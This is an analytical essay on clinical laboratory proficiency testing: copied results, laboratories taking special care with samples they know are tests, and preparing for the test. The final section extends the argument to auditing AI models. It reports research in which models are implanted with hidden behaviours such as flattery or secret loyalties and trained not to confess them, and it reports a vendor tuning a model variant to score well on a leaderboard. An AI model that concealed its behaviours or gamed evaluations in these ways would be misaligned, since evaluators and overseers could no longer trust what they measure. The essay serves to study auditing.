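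The laboratory objected that CMS's experts had no training in statistics, and the experts hadn't calculated any probabilities. But a rough calculation strongly supports them. Suppose independent results for a sample of about 180 are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 9, or 5%, which is on the low side for a method like this. Two honest laboratories would report the same whole number about 3% of the time. Nine would all report the same number about once in 200 billion samples.

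The laboratory's own worksheets added to the evidence against it. It had rounded 162.5 up to 163 but rounded 182.5 down to 182, 178.5 to 178 and 25.7 to 25. Each time it rounded down, its result matched that of at least four of the other eight laboratories. For one thyroid hormone it wrote down 701 and reported 700, the same as the six other laboratories that tested for it. The worksheets also gave most results for the test samples to one decimal place, whereas patients' results were almost always whole numbers, which suggests that the test samples had not been handled as part of the normal workload.

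The technician denied copying. The laboratory argued that she had no motive, since copying would have saved her no work, and that CMS had cited only four of the 13 laboratories where she worked. The judge pointed out that nobody had produced the results from the other nine. The laboratory also argued that it could not have referred a sample that never left the building. An appeals panel had already rejected this argument in a related case, holding that a laboratory that adopts another's values has in effect referred its sample. The judge agreed and upheld the revocation of the laboratory's certificate.

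Copying can also hurt honest laboratories. The provider's technical director pointed out that the provider was grading on a curve, so a cluster of copied results shifts the average and can make a competent laboratory look bad.

This kind of evidence works best against careless people who use imprecise methods. If an automated method reports whole numbers with a standard deviation of 1, two honest laboratories will agree on a sample about 27% of the time, and on all five samples in a round about once in 700. In a scheme with 258 laboratories, the size of the one Whetton described, nearly 50 pairs would therefore match completely by chance. A laboratory that copies its neighbour's results can also avoid a match by changing the last digit.

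The US rules make laboratories mostly responsible for preventing this. The international standard for test providers, ISO/IEC 17043, also requires providers to plan reasonable precautions against collusion and falsified results, and to decide what to do if they suspect either. One such precaution is to send different versions of a sample to different laboratories. This might have stopped the Detroit technicians, because all nine laboratories had received the same samples at the same time.

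### How much the rules catch

Detected cases of referral are rare. When CMS wrote the 2014 rule, it expected about six cases a year to qualify for the new, lighter sanctions, according to CAP Today. CMS's *CLIA Annual Laboratory Registry Overview* (2025) lists 15 laboratories sanctioned for improper referral in 2025. CMS imposed a plan of correction on all 15, fined nine, limited the certificates of four and revoked none. The registry lists three more fines for "unintentional" referral, apparently under New York State's own programme.

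Twelve of the 15 laboratories form six pairs, each sharing an owner or site. For example, Garden Grove Hospital in California and its blood-gas laboratory have the same street address but separate certificates. If each pair was one incident, there were only about nine incidents nationwide. The registry doesn't describe what happened, but this looks more like samples being misdirected inside hospitals than coordinated cheating.

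Serious cheating may not be rare, since the rules mostly catch people who leave evidence or report themselves. Ohio State reported itself, and the Hertzberg and Theranos cases began with complaints. The records of two sister laboratories may both show the same sample, but two managers who compare results by phone and then vary them slightly would probably not appear in any registry.

The rules are even less effective at catching special handling inside a single laboratory. In its guidelines, CMS tells inspectors to ask how often the laboratory tested the proficiency samples, whether the usual staff did the work, and whether the worksheets agree with the reported results. Inspectors should also check whether the laboratory reported patients' results on the same day, by the same procedure.

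These checks can expose some kinds of special handling. If an instrument stores every run, four measurements of one sample will appear in its log unless somebody deletes them. The signature on the attestation shows which analyst did the work, and an inspector could compare it with the staff rota. But in a laboratory with three analysts, it would be hard to show that somebody deliberately gave the samples to the best one.

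The registry lists no CMS sanctions in 2025 for repeated measurement or a hand-picked analyst, though its general label for serious non-compliance could cover a case or two. CMS limited nearly 50 certificates that year because laboratories had failed their proficiency tests. Laboratories may well have improved since Parsons and colleagues put the share making special efforts at about 60%, but hardly enough to explain why almost none were sanctioned for it.

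The penalties also give a laboratory that weighs the risks good reason to prefer the violations that are hardest to find. The mediocre laboratory in the earlier example has a 7.5% chance of failing a round. If it fails one, it only has to find the problem, retrain its staff and document what it did. Its performance becomes "unsuccessful" if it fails two consecutive rounds or two out of three, and the chance of that in a year of three rounds is about 1.6%. Even then, CMS can order training instead of a sanction if it is the first time.

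Referral would be a foolish way to avoid such a small risk, since CAP Today put the average loss from a revocation at $578,000. Measuring each sample twice removes most of the risk and may leave no trace except five extra lines in an instrument log.

The attestation is supposed to cover what the records can't show. It may deter some people, because signing a false statement is deliberate and makes it hard to plead ignorance later. But a signature doesn't prove that the statement is true. Hertzberg never signed the attestations for the three rounds in 1998, and according to CMS the technician signed them instead. The guidelines also let a director delegate the signature to a qualified supervisor, who can sign after the results have gone to the provider.

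An honest signature doesn't rule out special handling either. An analyst who recognises a test sample and takes more care with it can follow all seven clauses and sign honestly, but her result is still better than the one a patient would have got.

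## What happened when the same laboratories were tested openly and blind

An inspector can't see how much care an analyst takes with a sample, but researchers can measure the effect of that care by sending a laboratory the same material both openly and blind. A laboratory that handles both samples alike should do about equally well on each.

Researchers have compared the same laboratories' results on open and blind tests since the 1970s, mostly in the United States. Laboratories did better on open tests, by margins ranging from a fraction of a percentage point for HIV to 40 points or more in some early tests for drugs in urine.

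### Drugs in urine

LaMotte and colleagues (1977) made the first comparison, using data from two trials in 1973 and 1975. Laboratories received one set of urine samples as an open test, while hospital administrators and doctors submitted an identical set as if it came from ordinary patients. Peterson and Gaensslen (2001) report in *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing* that the laboratories detected a greater share of the drugs in the open samples in every case that allowed a comparison, but they don't give the size of the difference. (This is Joseph Peterson, not the James Peterson of the 2008 review.)

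Mason (1981) later examined blind samples that the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) had sent out between 1973 and 1980. Laboratories gave the right answer on 36% to 60% of them, compared with 100% on open tests. Two laboratories that took part in two blind studies in 1980 got 64% and 41% of their answers wrong, almost always by missing a drug in the sample.

Boone and colleagues (1982) looked at CDC tests from 1978 to 1980 that covered drugs, routine chemistry and blood lead. Blind scores were 27 percentage points below the laboratories' averages on mailed tests, and every laboratory performed unacceptably on the blind tests. But the same work also included visits to laboratories that were already struggling with the mailed tests. If the blind samples went to those laboratories too, the results describe weaker laboratories.

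Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985), in *Crisis in Drug Testing*, followed 13 laboratories that analysed urine for 262 methadone clinics. Each laboratory received 100 disguised samples a year from 1973 to 1981. Error rates varied widely between laboratories. The laboratories gave fewer correct answers and missed more drugs on the blind samples than on open tests, and their blind results did not improve significantly over the nine years even though the available methods did. This is strong evidence that the routine work was poor. It is weaker evidence of the size of the gap between open and blind results, because the open results came from separate CDC tests and covered only the last three years.

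These studies are also less independent than they look. Peterson and Gaensslen point out that nearly all of them used laboratories in programmes run by the CDC or the National Institute on Drug Abuse. Mason, Boone and Hansen therefore probably described some of the same laboratories, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected teams would be.

*Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (Davis, Hawks and Blanke, 1988) reports a pilot study in which fifty commercial laboratories volunteered to take part. The researchers added commonly abused drugs to some samples of drug-free urine, at the concentrations that casual use produces, and left the rest as blanks. They submitted samples both openly and blind. The laboratories did about as well on the open samples as those in existing schemes, but they had more "apparent" false negatives on the blind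 ones, meaning that they reported no drug in a sample that contained one.

The word "apparent" is needed because many laboratories report a drug only above some cut-off, and the level in a casual user's urine may fall below it. The organiser may then count a negative as wrong when it is correct under the laboratory's own rules. Davis and colleagues also reported significant difficulties in carrying out the blind tests and in comparing them with the open ones, so their study is better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is.

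### Fungi from tests and from patients

New York State has tested laboratories on their ability to identify fungi. This is slower than most blood chemistry and requires more judgement. Reilly (1999), in *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing*, compared the open test results of 188 laboratories between 1982 and 1994 with routine work at 88 of them. The routine work involved identifying the same species in samples from patients.

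Error rates were similar for *Candida albicans*, a very common yeast. Laboratories made significantly more errors on patients' samples for two related yeasts, *Candida tropicalis* and *Candida glabrata*, and for other common fungi that cause disease. Perhaps laboratories know *Candida albicans* well enough that extra care doesn't reduce errors.

Reilly also found the open results consistent enough to predict error rates on open tests accurately. For most of the species, though, they were still a poor guide to routine work. A regulator with only the open scores might have mistaken their consistency for accuracy.

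The test used ideal examples of each organism, grown in the best conditions, while a fungus from a patient may look less typical. Some of the gap may therefore come from the test samples being easier, and this design can't show how much.

### Blood lead

The blood-lead study by Parsons and colleagues avoided that problem. The samples came from the New York and Wisconsin state laboratories. According to Peterson and Gaensslen, an early report on 22 laboratories, evidently the study's first phase, says that the blood came from cows and goats that had eaten lead salts. The lead had therefore passed through a living animal, as it does in a patient, rather than being added to blood after it was drawn.

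Parsons and colleagues divided each of up to 72 pools of blood into portions. Up to 42 certified laboratories received some portions openly from the test provider, as usual, and others disguised as routine patients' specimens. The researchers scored both against the federal limits, which allow an error of 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10%, whichever is greater. Results from 11 to 19 pass if the true value is 15, and results from 54 to 66 pass if it is 60.

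The laboratories got unacceptable results on 4.5% of the open samples and 17.7% of the blind ones. Under the four-out-of-five rule, a laboratory would fail about 2% of its rounds at the open error rate and about 22% at the blind error rate.

Laboratories could produce nearly all of this gap by measuring each open sample twice and reporting the mean, while measuring each patient's sample once. If errors are random, independent and normally distributed, as in the earlier worked example, and 17.7% of single measurements fall outside the limits, the mean of two measurements falls outside 5.6% of the time. Nobody watched the analysts, so the calculation doesn't show that they did this.

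Laboratories varied widely around this average. In the first phase, 13 of the 22 laboratories scored significantly differently on open and blind samples, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Six of the 13 did worse on the blind samples, but not necessarily badly enough to fail under the federal rules. The other seven passed on the open samples but scored below the 80% pass mark on the blind ones. Two of these had discrepancies so large that they called for further investigation.

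The earlier estimate that about 60% of laboratories make special efforts on open samples is based on 13 laboratories out of 22. It is an inference from the laboratories' results. Some of the 13 may have had different results on open and blind samples for reasons other than effort, and some of the other nine may have made an effort too small for the statistics to detect.

Parsons and colleagues consider most of the differences clinically insignificant and unlikely to affect a laboratory's cumulative score. That is fair for the typical laboratory, since 15 of the 22 would have received the same verdict whether tested openly or blind. It is less reassuring for the other seven, because an unacceptable result was off by more than 4 micrograms. US guidance at the time treated 10 micrograms as the level of concern for children, so a child with a true level of 14 could get a result of 9, below that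 threshold.

This is even less reassuring for a regulator, who uses the test to find bad laboratories more than to assess the typical one. Seven of the 22 laboratories passed the open test, but their results on disguised samples did not justify a pass. Twenty-two laboratories are too few to be confident that the same proportion applied nationally, but if it did, nearly a third of blood-lead laboratories would have passed the open scheme and failed a blind one.

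### Where the gap nearly disappears

Other studies found a much smaller difference between open and blind results. In 1987 the American Association for Clinical Chemistry gave laboratories an open test for five drugs, including cannabis, cocaine and morphine, and 99.2% of the results were accurate. Critics objected that the laboratories had known about the test, so Frings, White and Battaglia ran a blind version in 1989 with 31 laboratories that confirmed every positive result by a second analysis. Accuracy was 97%, and there were no false positives.

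Peterson and Gaensslen call the two sets of results comparable, which is true for false positives. But the rate of false negatives rose from 0.8% to 2.36%, nearly threefold, which is not far from the fourfold rise in unacceptable results for blood lead. This makes sense because a second analysis catches a false positive whether or not the laboratory recognises the test, but nobody runs a second analysis on a negative, so extra care with the first one can still make a difference. Laboratories that confirm every positive are also probably better than average, which limits what we can learn from the study about other laboratories.

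The gap was even smaller for HIV testing. In a 12-month evaluation by the US Army, its testing laboratories gave correct results on 100% of open samples and 99.6% of blind ones. The blind errors were four false negatives in 1,098 samples.

Schalla and colleagues (1996) used an especially good design, splitting real specimens and sending one part to the testing laboratory as a patient's sample. Another part went to the CDC, which sent a portion of it to the same laboratory as an open test. Among 6,967 pairs, the laboratories got 14 wrong only in the blind test, 9 only in the open test and 2 in both. If errors were equally likely in either test, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 9 would happen about 40% of the time, so this is no evidence of a gap between blind and open performance. There were so few errors that the study also rules out a large gap.

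Peterson and Gaensslen note that small gaps are more common in studies from the late 1980s onwards, and presume that better technology and higher standards explain this. Those improvements may be part of the reason, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the early report on blood lead dates from 1996, the same year as Schalla's study. Peterson and Gaensslen also suggest that the gap depends on the substance, which fits the evidence better. Repeating an HIV test changes little because the result is usually a clear yes or no, while repeating a lead measurement helps because the result has to be within a few micrograms of the right number.

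Small studies can also miss a real gap. An organiser who counted only passes and failures would need nearly 90 open samples and as many blind ones to detect a difference as large as the one for blood lead (4.5% against 17.7%) in a single laboratory, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success. The US scheme sends 15 samples a year. Comparing the sizes of the errors would take fewer samples, but a regulator couldn't expect to identify individual offenders by sending an occasional blind sample.

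| Study | What the laboratories looked for | Open result | Blind result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMotte and colleagues | Drugs in urine | More drugs detected | Fewer drugs detected | Direction of the gap clearer than its size |
| Mason | Drugs in urine | 100% correct | 36–60% correct | Probably overlaps with other CDC studies |
| Boone and colleagues | Drugs, chemistry, blood lead | Average on mailed tests | 27 points lower | May over-represent struggling laboratories |
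| Hansen and colleagues | Drugs in urine, 13 laboratories | More correct answers | Fewer correct answers; very wide range of error rates | Open results came from separate tests |
| Davis and colleagues | Drugs in urine, 50 laboratories | Similar to existing schemes | More apparent false negatives | Volunteers; results hard to compare |
| Frings and colleagues | Five drugs in urine | 99.2% accurate (1987) | 97% accurate (1989) | Two separate studies; laboratories that confirmed every positive |
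| Schalla and colleagues | HIV, 6,967 split specimens | 11 errors | 16 errors | Too few errors to detect a small gap |
| Reilly | Fungi | Lower error rates for most species | Higher error rates for most species | Test organisms were ideal examples |
| Parsons and colleagues | Blood lead, up to 42 laboratories | 4.5% unacceptable | 17.7% unacceptable | Blind samples also pass through more hands |

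### What causes the gap

It is tempting to read every gap in the table as a measure of special handling. Some of them mix it with other things.

Differences in material are the easiest explanation to rule out. If test samples are easier than patients' samples, a study that compares the two will find a gap even if analysts treat them exactly alike. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking two portions from one pool and sending them to the laboratory by different routes. Any peculiarity of the material, or any mistake about the right answer, then affects both results and can't explain why the laboratory did worse on one portion. The studies by LaMotte, Schalla and Parsons did this, so they are stronger evidence about special handling than the fungus study or Hansen's, which compared different samples.

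The test material can also lower laboratories' scores. Rej (1995), in *Performance in Proficiency Testing*, describes an experiment in which New York laboratories measured HDL cholesterol in ordinary liquid serum and in a freeze-dried product. The standard deviation was 11.4% of the mean for the liquid serum and 52.1% for the freeze-dried product. Comparing an open test on freeze-dried samples with results on patients' blood could therefore hide a real gap, because the material would lower the open score while special handling raised it.

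Even when open and blind samples contain identical material, the blind ones are exposed to more errors in transport and paperwork. An open sample enters the laboratory's process late, and its result leaves by a special route. A disguised sample goes through every step that a patient's sample does, so somebody can mislabel it, leave it in a warm van or lose the report. Glenn and Hathaway (1979) resubmitted old control samples as patients' specimens in one hospital's chemistry laboratory. The measurements were about as good as on open samples, but the exercise turned up clerical errors, lost reports and requested tests that nobody had performed. These failures matter to patients, so a blind score ought to include them, but they aren't evidence that analysts were careless at the bench.

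Transport and paperwork errors may explain the results at the two laboratories with gross discrepancies, since swapping a sample tends to cause a larger error than hurrying a measurement. But to account for the whole blood-lead gap, such errors would have to ruin about 13% of the blind samples. In the HIV studies, where disguised samples also went through the ordinary channels, blind errors of all kinds came to less than 1%. Lead is harder to measure than HIV is to detect, but there is no obvious reason why lead samples would be harder to label.

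Another difference is that the doctor's order may not say which method to use, so a laboratory may choose a cheap, less sensitive one. Peterson and Gaensslen report this explanation for missed drugs in the studies by Hansen and Davis, and for the few false negatives in a blind HIV trial. This counts as special handling only if the laboratory reserves a more sensitive method for open tests.

When each laboratory takes both kinds of test, it is compared with itself, so the choice of laboratories can't create a gap between open and blind results. The choice does affect how far the result applies elsewhere, because volunteers like those in the Davis study are probably more confident in their work than laboratories that decline. Volunteers who know that disguised samples may arrive could also become more careful with every sample, which would shrink the gap. Parsons and colleagues hoped to use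 this effect, and suggested that occasional blind tests might deter laboratories from treating open samples more carefully than routine ones.

The remaining explanation is extra care, and there is some direct evidence for it. Rej describes a New York scheme for blood gases. An analyst who expects a blood gas test can recalibrate the instrument or replace its electrodes beforehand. Laboratories received four sets of samples by scheduled post and one from an inspector who arrived unannounced. They averaged 91.6% on the posted samples and 87.6% on the inspector's, a small but statistically significant difference.

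Both tests were open, so the analysts knew each time that they were being examined. The unannounced visit took away their time to prepare. The 4 points may therefore understate the effect of recognising a test, since an analyst is presumably still more careful than usual while an inspector watches, though some people work worse when watched.

In 2025, *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* cited anecdotes of laboratories still stopping their other work to concentrate on test samples and recalibrating their instruments for them.

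Extra care is the most likely explanation for most of the blood-lead gap, because the material and the laboratories were the same and paperwork would have to be implausibly bad to account for the difference. For the fungi and the early drug studies, how much of the gap extra care explains is unknown. Special treatment can also lead to worse results. Rej wrote that he had seen this in two decades of reviewing test records, because special treatment disrupts the analyst's routine.

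### Whether scores predict routine work

Open scores can still be useful when laboratories do worse on blind samples. If every laboratory did 10 points worse on routine work, the open scores would all be too high but would still rank the laboratories correctly. The gap in the blood-lead study was a more serious problem because it varied so much between laboratories. Some laboratories' results barely changed while others went from a pass to a fail, so a regulator couldn't correct for the gap by raising the pass mark.

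New York got more encouraging results by re-analysing patients' samples, in the work mentioned earlier in connection with bias. During annual inspections, state officials collected blood serum in which the laboratory had already measured either cholesterol or theophylline, an asthma drug. This method avoids most of the problems above, because the samples were real and nobody had singled them out for checking when the analysts measured them.

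Rej reports results from more than 200 laboratories. For theophylline, poor proficiency scores predicted unreliable routine work in 100% of cases, and good scores correctly ruled it out in 94%. For cholesterol, 88% of patients' results were within 10% of the reference value, compared with about 85% of results in the state's proficiency tests. The patients' results were slightly better, when they should have been noticeably worse if laboratories had been averaging out large random errors on the test samples.

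This is good evidence that for some common measurements an open score predicts the quality of the analysis well. It isn't conclusive even for cholesterol, because imperfect test material may have made the proficiency results look worse than they should. The approach works only for substances that survive storage and have a trustworthy reference method, and it doesn't cover samples that were lost or misdirected before anyone measured them.

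*The Validity of Proficiency Testing* (Lawson, Tholen and colleagues, 1995) proposed a different check, comparing laboratories' scores with their performance in the College of American Pathologists' other improvement programmes. This can show that a score reflects real competence, but it can't reveal special handling if the laboratories also know when the other programmes are measuring them.

In 2008, after reviewing the evidence for the CDC, Peterson and colleagues concluded that no single study unequivocally shows that taking part in proficiency testing reduces errors in routine work. Scores could still predict the quality of that work even if taking part does not improve it. But the group also described the assumption that scores are a valid predictor as largely untested, which seems fair, if a little harsh on the New York studies.

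The group recommended following a set of laboratories and hospitals for several years and recording both their test scores and their errors on patients' samples. No such study appears to have come out by December 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the blood-lead comparison in clinical laboratories either. (The Environmental Protection Agency ran a double-blind pilot for laboratories that test for lead in the environment, which EPA's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001) describes.)

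More recent work tends to use blind tests alone. *Blind testing in firearms*, a 2022 report on a forensic laboratory's programme of disguised cases, argues that open tests may overstate examiners' accuracy, partly because many are too easy. In medicine, *Novel methodology to assess sputum smear microscopy quality in private laboratories* (2012) describes a covert test of seven private laboratories that look for tuberculosis by microscope. Only two classified every specimen correctly, and three reported every positive specimen as negative.

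To check that their artificial specimens were readable, the researchers also slipped them into the work of the Indus Hospital laboratory, whose technicians didn't know about the test either and got them all right. So the private laboratories' errors were probably real. But none of the laboratories took an open test on the same material, so it is unknown whether the three that missed every case would have found them if they had known they were being tested.

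## Preparing for the test instead of the work

A laboratory can also raise its score while treating every test sample like a patient's. It takes the same kind of test three times a year and keeps the reports, so its staff eventually learn what to expect.

### What a laboratory can learn about the test

Some of what participants learn is trivial. A new participant may lose marks by reporting a result in the wrong units or writing it in the wrong box. Once the staff know the form, these mistakes stop and the score rises. But the form is used only for the test, so learning it doesn't improve the results that doctors receive.

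The range of the samples matters more. US rules require test samples to cover both normal and abnormal concentrations, but Peterson and colleagues report that providers keep the values well within instruments' usual operating range, because laboratories are more likely to disagree near the extremes. A laboratory that notices this can calibrate carefully in the middle of the range and neglect the ends. Most patients would be unaffected, but the neglect could matter a great deal to a diabetic who arrives unconscious or a newborn in intensive care, whose blood glucose may be close to the limit of what the instrument can measure.

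A laboratory manager with one day for training also knew which failures could lead to the loss of certification, because the substances that counted were on a federal list. The list dated from 1992 and had not changed when Peterson and colleagues wrote in 2008. It still included lactate dehydrogenase, which few doctors ordered any more, but not troponin or prostate-specific antigen. In 2005 the College of American Pathologists monitored 423 graded substances in its accreditation programme, and only 97 were on the federal list.

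When the answer is a name instead of a number, staff can learn which cases the provider uses most often. For example, someone who has studied the ideal fungal specimens from several years of New York's tests may become very good at recognising such specimens, but only a little better at recognising the imperfect ones that come from patients.

### Why scores rise with experience

Laboratories get better at proficiency tests. Lawson and colleagues report the share of unacceptable results in one of the College's surveys from 1987 to 1993, grouped by how long the laboratories had taken part.

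| Type of test | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine chemistry | 7.4% | 6.7% | 6.1% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Haematology (measurements) | 6.0% | 5.6% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Common immunology | 8.4% | 6.6% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Drug monitoring | 6.8% | 7.3% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.9% |

Except in drug monitoring, where results got worse before they got better, most of the improvement came in the first three or four years. Peterson and colleagues consider this consistent with a learning curve for the test itself. They attribute the slower progress that followed to more general improvements.

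They list six causes of rising scores. Three clearly help patients: laboratories find and correct faults in their methods, they switch to more accurate methods, and their staff become better trained. Two others raise scores without necessarily helping anyone: familiarity with the programme, and better test material and report forms. The sixth is that chronically poor performers either fix their problems or disappear from the figures. Patients benefit when a laboratory fixes its problems, but when it stops offering the analysis, they benefit only if their samples go to a better laboratory.

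Drop-out can have a large effect on the average error rate. Suppose that 90 laboratories get 5% of their results wrong and 10 get 30% wrong, for an average of 7.5%. If eight of the weak laboratories leave, the average falls to 5.5%, although no laboratory has improved. This drop is about as large as the whole fall in routine chemistry between the first year and the fourth.

It can't be the full explanation, because the College also followed individual laboratories and they improved too. An analysis of four types of test over three periods tried to separate the effect of experience from that of calendar time. Calendar time had a statistically significant effect in all 12 comparisons, and experience in only 5. If laboratories had mainly been learning the test, experienced laboratories should have clearly outperformed new ones in the same year.

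But four of those five significant results came from 1991–1993, the period with by far the most laboratories, so the smaller comparisons may have missed the effect. Calendar time also includes both better instruments, which help patients, and better test material, which doesn't. Lawson and colleagues argue that the better results of experienced laboratories support the validity of proficiency testing, since experience ought to make a laboratory better. But experienced laboratories would also have better results if they had only become better at the test.

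The best evidence of real improvement comes from laboratories' investigations of their own failures. In one College study that Peterson and colleagues describe, directors reviewed repeated unacceptable results. In half of the investigations, the laboratory found and corrected a technical problem, such as a faulty instrument or method. Directors blamed the test's format or material for only 4.4% of the failures. They had some reason to blame the test instead of their own laboratory, so the low figure is fairly convincing. It suggests that more familiarity with the format would have done little to help laboratories that kept failing, though it may matter more for newcomers.

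### The dispute between GAO and the regulator

By the early 2000s the official pass rates looked very good. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, questioned in *Clinical Lab Quality* (2006) whether those rates meant that laboratories were doing better work.

CMS pointed out that the share of laboratories with no proficiency test failure had risen from about 88% in 1998 to about 93% in 2003. A failure here means repeated unsatisfactory rounds. GAO agreed with the figures but broke them down by who inspected the laboratory. Among laboratories inspected by the College of American Pathologists, the share with a failure rose from 4.1% in 1999 to 6.8% in 2003. Among those inspected by the Joint Commission, a hospital accreditor, it rose from 6.6% to 7.8%. Both bodies mainly inspect hospital laboratories. The improvement was in laboratories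 inspected by state agencies and by COLA, another accreditor. Most of those laboratories are in physicians' offices.

GAO suspected that some of the worst offices were no longer counted. Many had moved to waived tests, which require neither inspections nor proficiency testing. Between 1998 and 2005, the share of laboratories subject to proficiency testing fell from about 30% to about 19%.

CMS replied that the more dramatic improvements had come before the recent growth in waived laboratories, and that excluding these laboratories from the data made no difference. GAO answered that the number of waived laboratories had already grown by about 26,600 between 1993 and 1998, and then by about another 33,700 by 2004. GAO also asked to see the analysis that excluded them, but CMS didn't provide one. COLA, which had an interest in defending physicians' offices, did not contest GAO's explanation.

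GAO's figures imply that the number of laboratories taking proficiency tests fell from about 53,000 in 1998 to 36,000 in 2005. Assuming about 12,000 had left by 2003, drop-out alone could account for the entire rise from 88% to 93% if those laboratories had been failing about two and a half times as often as the average. This is possible but somewhat unlikely. A 1998 study cited by Peterson and colleagues found that physicians' offices and other small sites had unsatisfactory results in 9% of test rounds, compared with 3% for hospital and independent laboratories. But small sites made up much of the average, so for drop-out to explain the whole rise, the ones that left would have to have been worse than typical offices. Drop-out probably explains a good part of the improvement but not all of it.

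GAO's hospital figures have a similar weakness. They cover whichever laboratories each body inspected in a given year, so failures could have risen because weaker hospitals joined the group. GAO was right that the national pass rate couldn't settle the question, but its own breakdown doesn't settle it either.

Westgard (2008), in *The Quality of Proficiency Testing*, compared the laboratories' rising scores to scores on the SAT, the US college admission test, which rose gradually as pupils got better preparation and fell when the test changed. He thought it would be good if proficiency testing drove bad laboratories out of business, but he worried that they were moving to waived tests instead, where regulators could see them least.

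### Checking the gains against a second test

CMS and GAO lacked a second measure of the same laboratories' work, one that nobody had prepared for, but researchers who study schools often have such a measure. In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a state test and rewarded or penalised schools according to their results. Some Kentucky pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test given to a sample of pupils, with no consequences for their schools.

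*The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) compared gains on Kentucky's state test with gains on a national test. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation on the state test, a very large gain for two years, but did not rise at all on the national test. In mathematics, gains on the state test between 1992 and 1996 were about four times as large as those on the national test.

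Pupils may not try as hard on a test that doesn't count, but that would lower their national scores every year, so it doesn't easily explain why the gains were smaller. The two tests also don't cover exactly the same content, so some of the extra learning may have been real but outside what the national test measured. Still, only about a quarter of the mathematics gain and none of the reading gain appeared on the national test, which is hard to reconcile with a broad improvement in teaching.

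The comparison can be made without catching a teacher doing something wrong. It also shows more than a single year's scores could, because a test that is a fair measure in its first year can become a poor one by its third.

### When to announce the content

Keeping a test's content secret to prevent this kind of preparation can backfire, as the economist Lazear (2006) showed in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*. He compared a test to police on a long road. If drivers know where the police are, they slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they don't know, they may slow down everywhere, but they may also speed the whole way if the police are few and the fines are low.

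Suppose a job requires 100 skills and the test covers 10 of them. The examiner receives a penalty equivalent to 50 hours of work for each tested skill it lacks. It cares only about the test and wants to minimise the total of its work and penalties.

If the organiser announces the 10 skills it will test, the examiner learns each one that takes less than 50 hours to learn and ignores the other 90. If the organiser keeps them secret, each skill has a 10% chance of being tested, so the average penalty for not knowing it is 5 hours. The examiner then learns only the skills that take less than 5 hours each.

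| Hours to learn one skill | If the organiser announces the 10 skills | If the organiser keeps them secret |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Learns 10 | Learns all 100 |
| 8 | Learns 10 | Learns none |
| 60 | Learns none | Learns none |

If each skill takes 3 hours to learn, learning everything takes 300 hours and avoids an expected penalty of 500, so keeping the content secret gets the examiner to learn every skill. At 8 hours per skill, learning everything takes 800 hours, and the examiner does better by learning nothing and accepting the penalty. Announcing the content would get it to learn 10 skills. Lazear therefore concludes that an organiser should announce the exact requirements to those who find learning difficult.

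The organiser has better options than either extreme. It could announce 60 skills and draw the 10 from those. Each skill then has a one in six chance of being tested, so an examiner who hasn't learned it loses 8.3 hours on average, and the examiner who needs 8 hours per skill learns all 60. Or the organiser could test 20 skills instead of 10. That doubles the expected loss to 10 hours per unlearned skill, and the same examiner learns all 100 without any announcement. Lazear's optimal rules therefore also depend on the cost of monitoring, because an organiser that can afford more testing has less need to announce what it will test.

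Under the four-out-of-five rule, an examiner that has mastered 95 of the 100 skills will pass 97.7% of rounds of five randomly chosen items. If failing a round loses the examiner 500 hours, learning the last five skills would save about 11 hours on average but take 15, so the examiner has no reason to learn them even when the test is secret.

The US clinical scheme announces which substances it tests but not the concentrations. That seems reasonable for a scheme that includes both large hospitals and two-room offices, since a small office facing a completely secret test might not prepare at all, like the high-cost learner in Lazear's model. It could also leave the scheme, as many did, but the model doesn't include that option.

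The model also leaves out the fact that most laboratories want to get patients' results right whether or not anyone checks, so they would learn some untested skills anyway. It assumes, too, that someone who prepares for a tested skill acquires it. That was doubtful in Kentucky and is more doubtful for AI evaluators.

### Tuning auditing methods to reference models

Suppose an organiser sends AI evaluators a reference model with a hidden behaviour, and one evaluator fails to find it. The evaluator learns the answer from its report, tries other tools on the same model until one works, and adopts that tool. The next reference model has a different hidden behaviour, but the organiser built it the same way, and the tool works again. The evaluator hasn't cheated, and it may believe it has got better at finding hidden behaviours when it may only have learned to detect traces of how the organiser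 builds its models.

AI developers have already fitted some of their products to a test. On the website LMArena, people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. In April 2025 Meta announced that a version of its Llama 4 model had placed second there, but that version was tuned for conversation and was not the one Meta released. The released version ranked about 30 places lower. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site beforehand. If all 27 were equally good, luck would still put the best score about two standard deviations above their true level.

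Evaluators have not had a proficiency test to prepare for, but researchers have developed auditing tools on models with implanted behaviours, and some have checked how well the tools work beyond those models. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams, three of which found the objective. One tool that helped was the sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features that a person can interpret.

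*AuditBench* (2026) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with an AI agent in place of the teams. It used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. To implant each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on transcripts of conversations that displayed it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method showed the model examples of discreet answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions.

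With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool, which gives the model varied raw text to continue without the usual conversation format, raised this to 58.0%. On models trained on documents, the agent using this tool succeeded in 86.6% of attempts after the milder concealment training and 82.6% after the stronger. On models trained on transcripts, the gains were modest and largely disappeared after the stronger concealment training.

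The likely reason is that a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour will tend to write more of them if allowed to. The tool finds the evidence researchers left behind when they implanted the behaviour. A dangerous tendency that arose in ordinary training would not come from such documents, so an evaluator could score over 80% on a test like this and still be poorly equipped for its routine work.

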